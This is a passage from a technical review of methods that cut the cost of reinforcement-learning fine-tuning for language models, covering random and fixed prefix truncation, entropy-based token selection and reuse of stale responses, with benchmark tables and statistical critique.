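| Token | Chance of inclusion | Weight if included |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 550 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 900 | 0.11 | 8.9 |
| 990 | 0.012 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 901 |

The average prefix has 550 tokens, so work that grows in proportion to length falls to 55%. Attention falls further because it grows with the square of length. Without a minimum, the retained fraction $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Its average is 1/2, but the average of its square is

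$$\int_0^1 u^2\,du = \frac{1}{3}$$

With the 100-token minimum, attention costs 37% of the original amount.

The disadvantage is noise, because a few nearly complete responses have a very large influence. The weights in a response add up to 100 if the cut comes at token 100, about 720 if it comes at token 550, and about 6,750 if the response stays whole. These totals average 1,000, as they should.

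To estimate the added noise, suppose all token gradients have the same length and are perpendicular to one another. Random prefix cutting makes the average squared length of the response's gradient 6.75 times that of the full gradient, and the last 100 tokens account for 69% of the total. Scattered masking that keeps 55% of the tokens makes it only 1.8 times that of the full gradient. For the same number of tokens, a prefix saves more computation but gives a noisier gradient.

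Sang and colleagues recommend a cut-off distribution whose inclusion probabilities don't fall too steeply. In this example, keeping one response in five whole and cutting the others at uniformly random points would cap the weights at five. The squared length would increase 1.9-fold instead of 6.75-fold, but the update would process 64% of the tokens instead of 55%.

### NAT on two models

Sang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B on four-fifths of DAPO-Math-17k, with five runs of each method. All methods used groups of eight and made the same number of updates. The accuracies are averages over 16 answers per problem:

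| Tokens in the update | Qwen3-8B: MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (GRPO) | 76.8% | 25.7% | 20.2% | 61.0% | 25.9% | 12.6% |
| Scattered half | 76.8% | 24.5% | 20.7% | 61.0% | 19.0% | 11.6% |
| Random prefix | 76.4% | 23.6% | 20.1% | 67.0% | 17.0% | 12.2% |
| First half | 63.3% | 19.0% | 15.9% | 36.1% | 3.7% | 2.7% |

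Because the 95% confidence intervals overlap on every benchmark, the paper concludes that random prefixes match GRPO. This is a weak test because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the averages is statistically significant, and wide intervals overlap easily.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the AIME 2024 score fell from 25.9% (±2.7 points) with GRPO to 17.0% (±7.9) with random prefixes, so the intervals just overlap. Testing the difference directly gives a p-value of about 0.03 if the intervals were calculated from the t distribution, as they should be with five runs, or about 0.09 if they were calculated from the normal distribution. The two-point drop on Qwen3-8B gives similar p-values. AIME 2025 scores hardly changed, and the smaller model did better on MATH with random prefixes. There is good evidence that random prefixes match GRPO on MATH with Qwen3-8B, but a real loss on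 AIME 2024 is quite possible.

The Qwen3-8B runs were also very short, with fewer than 30 updates from two passes over about 14,000 prompts in batches of 1,024. Each update averaged over 8,192 responses, eight for each prompt (veRL's batch size counts prompts), and this would have smoothed out much of the noise from the cuts. Longer training with smaller batches would be a harder test.

The savings in memory and time for Qwen3-8B were:

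| Tokens in the update | Peak memory | Update | Rest of the step | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (GRPO) | 47.7 GB | 312 s | 317 s | 628 s |
| Scattered half | 47.8 GB | 312 s | 319 s | 632 s |
| Random prefix | 39.2 GB | 220 s | 180 s | 401 s |
| First half | 33.8 GB | 183 s | 181 s | 365 s |

Random prefixes reduced peak memory by 18% and update time by 29%. The whole step became 227 seconds shorter, but only 91 of those seconds came from the update. The other 136 came from generation and everything else outside the update, which NAT does not change.

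One possible explanation is that the models trained on prefixes wrote fewer very long responses, since the whole batch waits for the longest one. A large fall in average length is less likely, because it would also have reduced update time, which fell by only 29% even though the update skipped about 45% of the tokens. Lower memory use might also have sped up other parts of the software. Random prefixes and fixed halves took almost the same time outside the update on Qwen3-8B, which fits the memory explanation, but on Qwen2.5-Math-7B they took 109 and 56 seconds respectively.

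Sang and colleagues don't report response lengths, so the cause is unclear. The time saved in the update alone would have made the step 15% shorter instead of 36%.

### BPPO's fixed prefix

BPPO also backpropagates through only the start of each response, but without random cuts or reweighting. Zhao and colleagues set the prefix to half the *average* response length. They also tested this rule separately from BPPO's pair selection, by applying it to every response in the group. The first three rows average over groups of 8, 16 and 32:

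| Task and model | Average length in tokens | All tokens | Prefix only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 262 | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 380 | 45.8% | 46.0% |
| Geometry with images, Qwen3-VL-4B | 3,039 | 48.8% | 48.0% |
| MATH, Qwen3-8B with DAPO | not given | 87.1% | 87.0% |

This rule lowered scores by at most one point across all the tests. It also saved little time, making training on GSM8K and MATH between 1.06 and 1.20 times as fast.

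Zhao and colleagues then varied the prefix length while training on one correct and one incorrect response per group. Accuracy rose quickly as the prefix grew from 5% to 25% of the average length, then levelled off. At 50%, accuracy was 75.9% on GSM8K and 45.7% on MATH, compared with 76.6% and 46.0% for complete responses. This small drop is probably real, because adding the prefix rule to pair selection lowered accuracy in every comparison they report on these two datasets, by an average of about 0.6 points.

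### Why did one fixed cut fail?

The prefix rule is the most likely reason the fixed cut failed in NAT's experiment but not in BPPO's. The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because both groups trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on MATH. Response length doesn't explain the difference. NAT's responses were typically about 800 to 1,250 tokens long, judging by the 54–56% of tokens that its random prefixes retained, while BPPO's rule lowered scores by less than a point on average with 3,000-token responses. Long training didn't cause the loss on Qwen3-8B either, because that run had fewer than 30 updates.

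If four responses have 100, 200, 300 and 600 tokens, their average length is 300, so BPPO's rule keeps up to 150 tokens of each, and the update includes all of the shortest response. The rule in NAT's experiment keeps 50, 100, 150 and 300 tokens, which leaves out the end of every response. The final answer usually comes at the end, so under this rule the update never directly trains the model to state the answer in the required format or to stop.

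There is also a theoretical difference. For a cut at a fixed token $K$, leaving aside the division by response length, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_{t \le K}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

This is the gradient of the expected reward when training changes only the choice of the first $K$ tokens and the current policy generates the rest. It is a sensible objective, though not the full one. BPPO's rule is close to this case because one response barely changes the average length.

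The result no longer holds if backpropagation stops halfway through each response. Token $t$ then gets an update only if the response is at least $2t$ tokens long, which depends on tokens the model generates later. Choices that make a response end early therefore get too little credit.

The results from Sang and colleagues are consistent with a problem in how the model ends its responses. On MATH, Qwen3-8B trained on the first halves of responses could still find the answers but gave them less reliably. It solved 90.2% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.1% under GRPO, but its average accuracy was 13.5 points lower.

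The fixed cut may also have prevented improvement rather than harmed the model. Zhao and colleagues measured 60.6% on MATH for the untrained Qwen3-8B, close to the NAT study's 63.3% after training on first halves. This comparison is rough because the two groups tested the model differently and the NAT study gives no untrained score.

The collapse of Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably had other causes. Its learning rate was 20 times that of Qwen3-8B, and it made ten passes over the data, while Qwen3-8B made two. The confidence interval for its MATH score was ±26.5 points, so the five runs must have ended with very different scores.

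Hwang and Kim trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a cut at token 512, and the model didn't collapse. The maximum length was 1,024 tokens, so updates covered many of the shorter responses in full. Averaged over six benchmarks, this cut kept about 60% of GRPO's improvement over the untrained model, and a uniform random cut with reweighting kept about 90%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 77% and 94%. GRPO improved the first model by only about three points and the second by about two, so these percentages are imprecise.

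No experiment compares a cut at half of each response's length with one at half the average length on the same model and data. Such a comparison would test this explanation directly.

### Choosing the cut-off distribution

PS-PPO (prefix-sampling PPO) uses the same weights as NAT but calculates a separate cut-off distribution for each prompt. Hwang and Kim designed it after finding that the outcome of a response often seems clear well before the end. They took one Qwen2.5-Math-7B response to each MATH-500 problem and sampled 32 continuations from its halfway point. Among responses that ended correctly, 83% already had at least an 80% chance of success at the halfway point, and 93% did at the three-quarter point.

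These figures overstate how much the first half of a response affects the outcome. The untrained model solved 82.5% of MATH-500 problems, so many problems would have passed the 80% mark with no prefix. Hwang and Kim don't report the share that pass it with an empty prefix.

PS-PPO looks for the least noisy cut-offs with an average prefix of $B$ tokens. Let $w_t$ be the average squared length of token $t$'s signed update. If the updates of different tokens are uncorrelated, random cuts add noise in proportion to

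$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\left(\frac{1}{q_t}-1\right)$$

For a fixed budget $B$, which is the sum of the $q_t$, this is smallest when

$$q_t = B\,\frac{\sqrt{w_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}\sqrt{w_j}}$$

A prefix that includes a token also includes every earlier one, so $q_t$ can't increase along the response. Where the formula would make it increase, the software gives neighbouring positions a common value. It also caps $q_t$ at 1.

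Measuring $w_t$ would require the full backward pass that the method is trying to avoid. PS-PPO therefore approximates it with the product of two numbers from the forward pass. One is the squared length of the output-layer gradient. The other is an upper bound on how uncertain the reward still is at position $t$:

$$u_t = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \big|\,p\,\pi_t^+(v) - (1-p)\,\pi_t^-(v)\,\big|$$

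Here $p$ is the prompt's success rate, and $\pi_t^+(v)$ and $\pi_t^-(v)$ are the average probabilities of token $v$ at position $t$ in correct and incorrect responses. When $p = 0.5$, $u_t$ is 0.5 if $\pi_t^+$ and $\pi_t^-$ are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

The uncertainty factor doesn't follow from the aim of reducing noise. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so apart from the effect of different response lengths, the average squared advantage is the same at every position and doesn't shrink once the outcome is clear. The derivation replaces this average with the remaining variance of the reward, which is accurate only while the expected reward stays close to the prompt's average. The update is still unbiased, as it is for any positive $q_t$, but these cut-offs don't minimise its noise.

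Hwang and Kim trained on the harder MATH problems with groups of eight. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens, the update times and average accuracies over six benchmarks were:

| Method | Average prefix budget | Update time per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 32.9% |
| DAPO | full response | 3.23 s | 37.4% |
| PS-PPO | 512 tokens | 2.56 s | 37.8% |
| PS-PPO | 256 tokens | 2.01 s | 37.5% |
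| PS-PPO | 128 tokens | 1.77 s | 37.9% |
| PS-PPO | 64 tokens | 1.15 s | 34.0% |

With a budget of 128 tokens, the update took 45% less time than DAPO's, including 0.43 seconds to calculate the cut-offs. Peak memory was 15–17% lower than with full-response methods. When the maximum length rose to 4,096 tokens, the update took 2.4 seconds instead of 7.8, with nearly the same accuracy on MATH-500 and two years of AIME. These times exclude generation. At 64 tokens, most of the improvement from training disappeared, even though the gradient was still unbiased.

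PS-PPO also scored about two points higher than plain GRPO, which averaged 36.0%. As with DPPO, the added noise is unlikely to explain the gain. Its source is unclear because no run used PS-PPO's objective with full responses. Chance may explain some of it, since solving one more problem on a single year of AIME adds 3.3 points to that benchmark's score.

The method also works with continuous rewards. On two text-generation tasks, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached an average reward of 6.7 after 3.2 hours of training with PS-PPO, and 7.1 after 7.3 hours with DAPO. The trade-off was similar for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which reached 7.9 after 4.4 hours with PS-PPO and 8.1 after 11.3 hours with DAPO.

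### A prefix that grows during training

In *Well Begun, Half Done*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train only on the openings of responses because they expect better openings to improve everything that follows. They took correct and incorrect responses from distilled Qwen models, kept the first 15% of each, and had the same model continue each opening eight times. Openings from incorrect responses lowered accuracy by up to 27.5 points, and those from correct responses raised it by up to 20.2. Adding "wait" or "however" after a bad opening recovered at most 9.2 points.

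PPPO (progressive prefix-token policy optimisation) begins by training on the first 15% of each response. Whenever validation accuracy stops improving, it extends this prefix by five percentage points, up to 35%. It also scores prefixes differently from GRPO. The model writes eight responses to a prompt, then eight new continuations from the prefix of each. A prefix's reward is the number of correct answers among its nine endings, the original and the eight new ones.

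Averaged over five benchmarks, the accuracies were:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | DAPO | PPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.1% | 43.9% | 46.5% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0% | 60.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.7% | 64.4% | 68.9% | 74.3% |

PPPO beat DAPO by about five points while training on 25–29% of the tokens. The headline gain of 18 points is over the untrained 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, where the gain over DAPO was 11.4 points.

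PPPO's lead seems to come from the extra continuations rather than the shorter updates. When Sun and colleagues scored each opening by a single ending, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 60.5%, about the same as GRPO and four points below DAPO. Four continuations raised the average to 66.1% and eight to 69.4%, while 16 added almost nothing. If an opening leads to a correct answer half of the time, a single ending is equally likely to score it as right or wrong, whereas the average of nine endings has a ninth of the variance.

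PPPO's cut depends on each response's length, like the cut that failed in NAT's experiment. Even with single endings, the model improved by 3.5 points over its untrained score, which fits the view that such cuts limit learning without necessarily making the model worse. These experiments used Qwen3's thinking mode, which may also have made the models more reliable, even before training, at finishing their answers. The gradual schedule helped too, scoring 2.2 points higher than a constant 35% prefix.

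Sun and colleagues report no training times. Their objective sets the gradient of later tokens to zero, and Hwang and Kim point out that software often does this with a mask, so the model still processes the full response. Deleting those tokens before the forward pass would save more computation. But most of the tokens PPPO generates belong to continuations that never enter the update, so it shifts work from the update to generation.

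With a different training signal, the model may not have to generate the rest of the response. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities at every token, so training doesn't have to wait for a final answer. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that students improved when they trained on only the openings of their responses. Giving an untrained student the teacher's openings to continue helped much less, so the training must also have changed how students wrote the rest. GRPO can't skip generating the rest, because its reward depends on the final answer.

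## Which tokens carry the learning signal?

The tokens that change the model most are usually the ones it was unsure about. Training on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens gives roughly the same accuracy as training on all of them, at least for models of up to 8 billion parameters. This saves little computation because the chosen tokens are scattered through the response, so most methods that train on selected tokens aim for higher accuracy or steadier training.

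GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, although few tokens involve much of a choice. After "the square root of 144 is", the model is practically certain to write "12". At the start of the next sentence it might write "so", "but" or "alternatively", and the rest of the solution may depend on which it picks.

### Entropy, surprisal and the gradient

The surprisal of a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. Entropy is the average surprisal over everything the model could have written at that position:

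$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Entropy describes the position before the model chooses, and surprisal describes the token it chose. With natural logarithms, two positions compare as follows:

| Probabilities | Entropy | Token written | Surprisal | Length of logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.02 | 0.10 | the 0.98 token | 0.02 | 0.03 |
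| 0.98, 0.02 | 0.10 | the 0.02 token | 3.91 | 1.39 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 | the 0.5 token | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 | the 0.2 token | 1.61 | 0.99 |

The last column follows from the softmax function. With respect to the logits, the gradient of the log-probability of the written token $i$ is $e_i - p$, the prediction error that appears in SALT's output-layer gradient. Its length is

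$$\sqrt{(1-p_i)^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} p_j^2}$$

which always lies between $1-p_i$ and $1.42(1-p_i)$. A near-certain token therefore sends almost nothing back through the network, whatever its advantage.

*GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves that for near-certain tokens, the ratio between the logarithms of this length and the entropy approaches 1. It also finds a strong correlation in Qwen2.5 models between entropy and the size of the gradient over all the parameters, on logarithmic scales. Entropy, which takes little compute to calculate, can therefore stand in for gradient size, except when the model samples an unlikely token at a position where another token was nearly certain, as in the second row.

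### The 80/20 result and its retests

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, trained Qwen3 base models with DAPO on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. They describe these tokens as forks, where the model chooses between lines of reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as when trained on all tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 5.2 points higher than with all-token training on AIME 2024 and 4.8 points higher on AIME 2025, and the 32-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 and 11.0 points. Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

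Several groups repeated the comparison in 2026 while testing methods of their own. Besides Lv, Zhang and Zhang, they include Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, and Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Is Not Enough*. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) adds a comparison between few and many updates per batch. The figures are percentages, averaged over each group's benchmarks except in the row for AIME 2024:

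| Source | Model and method | All tokens | Top 20% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* | Qwen2.5-7B, 2 updates per batch | 38.7 | 35.4 | −3.3 |
| the same | Qwen2.5-7B, 16 updates per batch | 36.0 | 35.0 | −1.0 |
| Lv, Zhang and Zhang | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 38.8 | 39.6 | +0.8 |
| the same | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO | 41.1 | 40.0 | −1.1 |
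| the same | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 49.5 | 46.4 | −3.0 |
| the same | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 48.5 | 48.8 | +0.3 |
| the same | Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | +0.5 |
| Lv, Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 12.2 | 11.6 | −0.5 |
| the same | Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 18.5 | 17.9 | −0.7 |
| the same | Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 29.1 | 29.9 | +0.8 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text only, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 21.4 | +1.4 |
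| the same | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, images | 57.1 | 56.5 | −0.6 |
| the same | Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, images | 50.0 | 48.2 | −1.8 |

The average difference is −0.6 points, and 11 of the 13 differences are smaller than two points. Both Lv groups used a single random seed, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The retests agree with the original result at 8 billion parameters, but none used a model with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the sizes at which the large gains appeared.

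### Low-probability tokens and repeated updates

Other researchers have recommended nearly the opposite, restraining low-probability tokens because their large gradients outweigh those of other tokens. Many of these tokens occur at high-entropy positions, yet researchers have reported gains from both approaches. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* attributes the contradiction to the number of updates made from each batch of responses. The 80/20 experiments used 16 updates per batch, while the experiments that restrained low-probability tokens used two.

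After a small update, the importance ratio of a token with probability $p$ has a variance of roughly

$$\text{Var}(\rho) \approx \kappa^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the size of the update. The ratio of a token with probability 0.1 thus varies 81 times as much as that of a token with probability 0.9. As updates accumulate, low-probability tokens cross the clipping limits first and lose their gradients. In the study's DAPO run with 16 updates per batch, clipping removed 35–50% of tokens with probabilities below 0.4 but only 5–15% of those above 0.8. Low-probability tokens therefore dominate the early updates from a batch, and likelier ones dominate the later updates.

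The study also measured the gradients of separate sets of tokens. Tokens with probabilities below 0.2 gave a gradient 409% as long as the full one, high-entropy tokens gave 340%, and tokens with probabilities above 0.8 gave 50%. Each figure is more likely an average over the set's own tokens than the set's contribution to the full gradient. A contribution can be longer than the full gradient if others cancel it, but the tokens between 0.2 and 0.8 would then need a gradient at least 2.6 times as long as the full one, pointing largely against that of the low-probability tokens.

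In that case, the 409% describes the effect of a typical low-probability token and is a poor guide to the set's total contribution. If 5% of tokens had probabilities below 0.2 and 80% had probabilities above 0.8, their total contributions would be about 20% and 40% of the full gradient's length, respectively. The high-probability tokens would contribute more because there are so many of them.

The retest in the same study partly supports the explanation. Entropy selection lost 3.3 points with two updates per batch and only 1.0 point with 16, when clipping had already removed many of the unstable tokens. But the runs with 16 updates also used mini-batches a quarter of the size, so the number of updates wasn't the only difference.

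The study's method, ACPO (adaptive clip policy optimisation), keeps more low-probability tokens instead of selecting among them. It sorts tokens into five probability ranges and widens the clipping limits where the ratios vary most. Average accuracy rose from 38.7% to 39.9% with two updates per batch, and from 36.0% to 38.7% with 16. At least some of the tokens that clipping normally removes seem to be useful.

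### Scores that go beyond entropy

Two tokens with the same entropy can have very different effects on the update if their responses have different advantages. Lv, Zhang and Zhang designed GMTS (gradient magnitude-based token selection) to allow for this. It scores each token by

$$\delta_{i,t} = |H_{i,t}\,\omega_{i,t}|$$

where $\omega_{i,t}$ is the number that multiplies the token's score gradient in the update. Without a KL penalty, it is the importance ratio times the advantage, or zero if the token has been clipped. In a group with two correct responses out of eight, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, so a token in a correct response can qualify with a third of the entropy.

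Training on the top 20% of tokens by this score beat entropy selection in all five mathematics comparisons, by 1.3 to 3.4 points, and beat training on all tokens by 0.4 to 2.4 points. On the two larger models, trained with DAPO, more than three-quarters of the gain over training on all tokens came from the small AIME benchmarks. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter runs made one update per batch, so clipping did not affect their results.

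The Relative Surprisal Index, from Lv, Zheng and colleagues, compares a token's surprisal with the entropy at its position:

$$\text{RSI}_t = 1 - \frac{-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{H_t}$$

It averages to zero over the tokens the model could write. In the first position of the earlier example, it is 0.79 for the likely token and −39 for the unlikely one. In the second, it is 0.33 for the 0.5 token and −0.56 for the 0.2 token. The method keeps tokens whose values fall between −6 and an upper limit, so it drops the most predictable tokens and the most surprising ones.

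Accuracy was higher than with GRPO by 2.1 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 3.3 for the 3-billion and 2.2 for the 7-billion. These gains are probably overstated, because each model used a different upper limit (0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 respectively), and that limit was the one of the three that scored best on the test benchmarks. For each model, the other two limits gave gains of only 0.1 to 1.1 points.

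It is also unclear why the upper limit helps the smaller models. For a choice between two tokens, a limit of 0.8 removes tokens with probabilities above about 0.98, and 0.9 removes those above 0.9999. A limit of 0.95 removes only tokens whose probability is within about one in 180 million of 1, and these have almost no gradient. Removing them does change the averaging, because the method divides each response's sum by the number of tokens it keeps, so responses with many predictable tokens get more weight. A run with the same weights but no deleted tokens would show whether this explains the gain.

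In *Beyond Entropy*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) train on only the 10% of tokens whose predicted distributions differ most from the response's average distribution. On Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, they report average pass@4 gains of 4.4% over GRPO and 5.0% over entropy selection, so entropy selection is again slightly behind GRPO. Their criterion can select quite different tokens from entropy. For example, when the model is certain of an uncommon word, its distribution is about as far from the average as possible, but the gradient there is almost zero.

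### Does a random selection do as well?

If most tokens were interchangeable, a random 20% would work as well as the top 20% by entropy. Jin and colleagues tested this with three runs at each setting. They trained one model on 54,400 text problems and tested it on AIME 2024, and trained another on 2,100 problems with images and tested it on five visual benchmarks:

| Tokens kept | Text: highest entropy | Text: random | Images: highest entropy | Images: random |
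|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.7% | 14.1% | 56.1% | 55.8% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 16.4% | 56.2% | 56.0% |
| 40% | 20.0% | 16.1% | 56.5% | 56.1% |
| 80% | 19.6% | 17.4% | 56.2% | 56.1% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 56.5% | 56.5% |

On text, entropy selection was clearly better than random selection. At 20%, the gap was five points, and every entropy run beat every random one. Entropy selection led full training by only 1.4 points, which is within the variation between runs.

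Training on a random 80% of the tokens should barely change the gradient, but it lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, and reducing the share to 20% lowered it by only one more. Something other than lost signal may have held the random runs back, so the five-point gap may overstate the value of selecting tokens by entropy. In the NAT experiments, training on a random half of the tokens matched full GRPO on MATH, although it too scored lower on AIME 2024.

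With images, the choice of tokens made almost no difference. Jin and colleagues suggest this is because a clear image removes uncertainty. When the model reads a number off a diagram, the token it produces depends heavily on the image, so the model is confident about it. They added noise to the images and identified the 20% of tokens whose predictions changed most. Only 59% of these were also in the top 20% by entropy.

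VEPO multiplies each token's entropy by a measure of the token's sensitivity to the image. It scored 58.8% on seven benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 57.1% for GRPO on all tokens.

### Memory and time

Like random masking, these methods keep scattered tokens, so the update still has to process the full response. They also need the model's predictions at every position to rank the tokens.

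Jin and colleagues nevertheless report that a VEPO step took about 10% less time than a GRPO step, despite an extra forward pass with the noisy image. By their figures, entropy selection alone saved about 22%. They attribute the saving to updating fewer tokens, but shorter responses could also explain it. With the Relative Surprisal Index, average response length in testing fell by 10% for the smallest model and 23% for the largest. If responses also shorten during training, both generation and the update become faster.

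Selecting scattered tokens can save some memory at the output layer. For example, keeping a fifth of the positions reduces the logits and their gradient to a fifth of their size. But computing the output-layer loss in chunks saves more memory and leaves the parameter gradient unchanged.

Lee and Tong, working with LoRA adapters, mainly wanted to reduce memory use. They introduced S-GRPO, a stochastic version of GRPO that includes only some of each response's tokens in the loss. Their token-selecting methods raised the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, from 46% to over 70%. Full-token GRPO barely helped, so the selection seems to have improved learning as well as saving memory.

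Kim and colleagues compute a gradient for only the first token of each response. Their method, root-token policy optimisation, teaches a model when to reason at length and when to answer directly, a choice the model makes with that token. For each prompt, the method forces eight responses to use long reasoning and eight to answer directly, then rewards each choice by the number of correct answers that follow. As with any prefix, the update can discard the rest of the response.

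For eight responses of 12,000 tokens, they calculate these memory peaks:

| Model | GRPO on all tokens | First token only | First token only, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 147 GiB | 41 GiB | 19 GiB |
| 7 billion parameters | 436 GiB | 155 GiB | 51 GiB |

They also report using about 2% of the training compute of AdaptThink, an earlier method with the same purpose. Most of that difference comes from using 1,000 prompts for reinforcement learning instead of 40,000. By their accounting, updating every token on the same 1,000 prompts would have increased total training compute only 1.8-fold.

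The method teaches a choice between two existing ways of answering, so it can't replace ordinary GRPO. Qwen3-8B averaged 78.6% on three mathematics benchmarks when it always reasoned at length. After supervised training on both styles, it reasoned at length on 57% of problems and scored 63.8%. Root-token training reduced these figures to 45% and 62.0%.

### Are low-gradient tokens redundant?

A small gradient doesn't make a token redundant, because thousands of small gradients can add up if they point the same way. Lv, Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy. The model scored 35.8%, compared with 13.0% before training and 41.1% when trained on all tokens, so these supposedly uninformative tokens alone gave 81% of the improvement from full training. In the retest with two updates per batch, training on only the lowest 80% and training on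 only the highest 20% each gave about 85% of that improvement.

These results show that either set can train the model alone, but not how much each contributes when both are present. Optimisers such as Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescale each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. A set of tokens with small gradients, used alone, can therefore move the model almost as fast as a set with large gradients.

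Whether dropping tokens biases the update depends on how the rule chooses them. Entropy depends only on the prompt and the text so far. If a rule drops every token at positions below a fixed entropy, the average update is still a valid policy gradient for the choices at the remaining positions, as it is with a cut at a fixed token. The model simply gets no direct training on the other choices. (A top-20% rule comes close to this, although its threshold shifts a little with each batch.)

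A rule that looks at the token the model actually wrote can cause a further bias. Take the position with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and suppose that responses passing through it have an average advantage of $a$, whichever token the model writes. The likely token's logit rises by $0.02a$ when the model writes that token and falls by $0.98a$ when it writes the other. On average, the two cancel:

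$$0.98 \times 0.02a - 0.02 \times 0.98a = 0$$

The Relative Surprisal Index drops the unlikely token, whose index is −39, and keeps the likely one. The average is then $0.0196a$ instead of zero. If the reasoning so far was better than average, training raises the likely token's probability, although neither choice affected the reward. Token-by-token clipping causes a similar bias. The dropped token might also be the error that made an answer wrong, in which case the update omits the penalty that would discourage it.

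To separate redundancy from bias, an experiment could keep every high-entropy token and a random tenth of the low-entropy ones, giving each sampled low-entropy token ten times its usual weight. This would restore the full gradient on average. If it scored no better than dropping all the low-entropy tokens, they would probably be redundant, provided the large weights didn't add too much noise.

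## Can responses be used for more than one update?

A response can often be used for two to four updates, provided that the software limits its age or stops reusing it once the model has changed too much since generating it. In tests on mathematics and agent tasks, such reuse reduced the number of responses needed by half to two-thirds. Repeating updates on every batch without these limits speeds up learning at first but later makes the model worse.

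Reuse spreads the time spent on generation over more updates. If generation takes a fraction $g$ of a step and each batch serves $K$ updates instead of one, the time per update falls to

$$\frac{g}{K} + (1-g)$$

of its former value. With $g = 0.7$, four updates per batch cut the time per update by about half. With $g = 0.2$, as in tool calling, they cut it by only 15%. The whole run speeds up this much only if a repeated update teaches the model as much as a fresh one.

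### How drift builds up over a long response

Training is on-policy when the current policy generated the responses, and off-policy when an earlier version or another model did. Gholipour and colleagues define policy lag, or staleness, as the number of steps between the policy that generated a response and the one being trained on it. A response can be stale the first time it is used. If the software splits a large batch into 16 parts and makes one update on each, the responses in the last part are 15 updates old by the time they are used.

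An exact correction for staleness would weight each response by its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. This weight is the product of the same ratio for each token. For a 4,000-token response, it is $1.001^{4000}$, or about 55, if every token has become 0.1% more likely, and about 0.018 if every token has become 0.1% less likely. Random changes also accumulate. If the token ratios vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 5%, the squared weight averages about 22,000, so 22,000 stale responses give roughly as precise an estimate as one fresh response.

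GRPO clips each token's ratio separately to avoid these extreme weights. In the first example every ratio is 1.001, well within the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, so the response keeps its normal influence. The price is some bias. A token's own ratio corrects for the choice of that token, but not for the changed probability of reaching that point in the text, which is the product of all the earlier ratios:

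$$R_{t-1} = \prod_{j=1}^{t-1} \rho_j$$

Training on moderately stale responses does little harm in practice. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that off-policy GRPO matched or outperformed on-policy GRPO while sending new parameters to the generation software less often. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* offers a theoretical reason by deriving this kind of update without assuming that the current policy generated the data.

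### Responses up to 1,023 updates old

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) tested much staler data. Its method, Mu-GRPO, has four stages. Each stage generates eight responses to each of 32,768 prompts, then makes 1,024 updates, each on 32 of the prompts. The paper's standard GRPO baseline makes four updates between generation phases.

Both methods use each response only once, so Mu-GRPO doesn't need fewer responses. It saves time by generating them in four long sessions instead of 1,024 short ones. The GPUs exchange parameters less often, and the training software doesn't take up memory during generation. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was:

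| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per phase | GRPO, 1,024 updates | Mu-GRPO, 1,024 updates | Hours (first / last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% | 22.7 / 18.6 |
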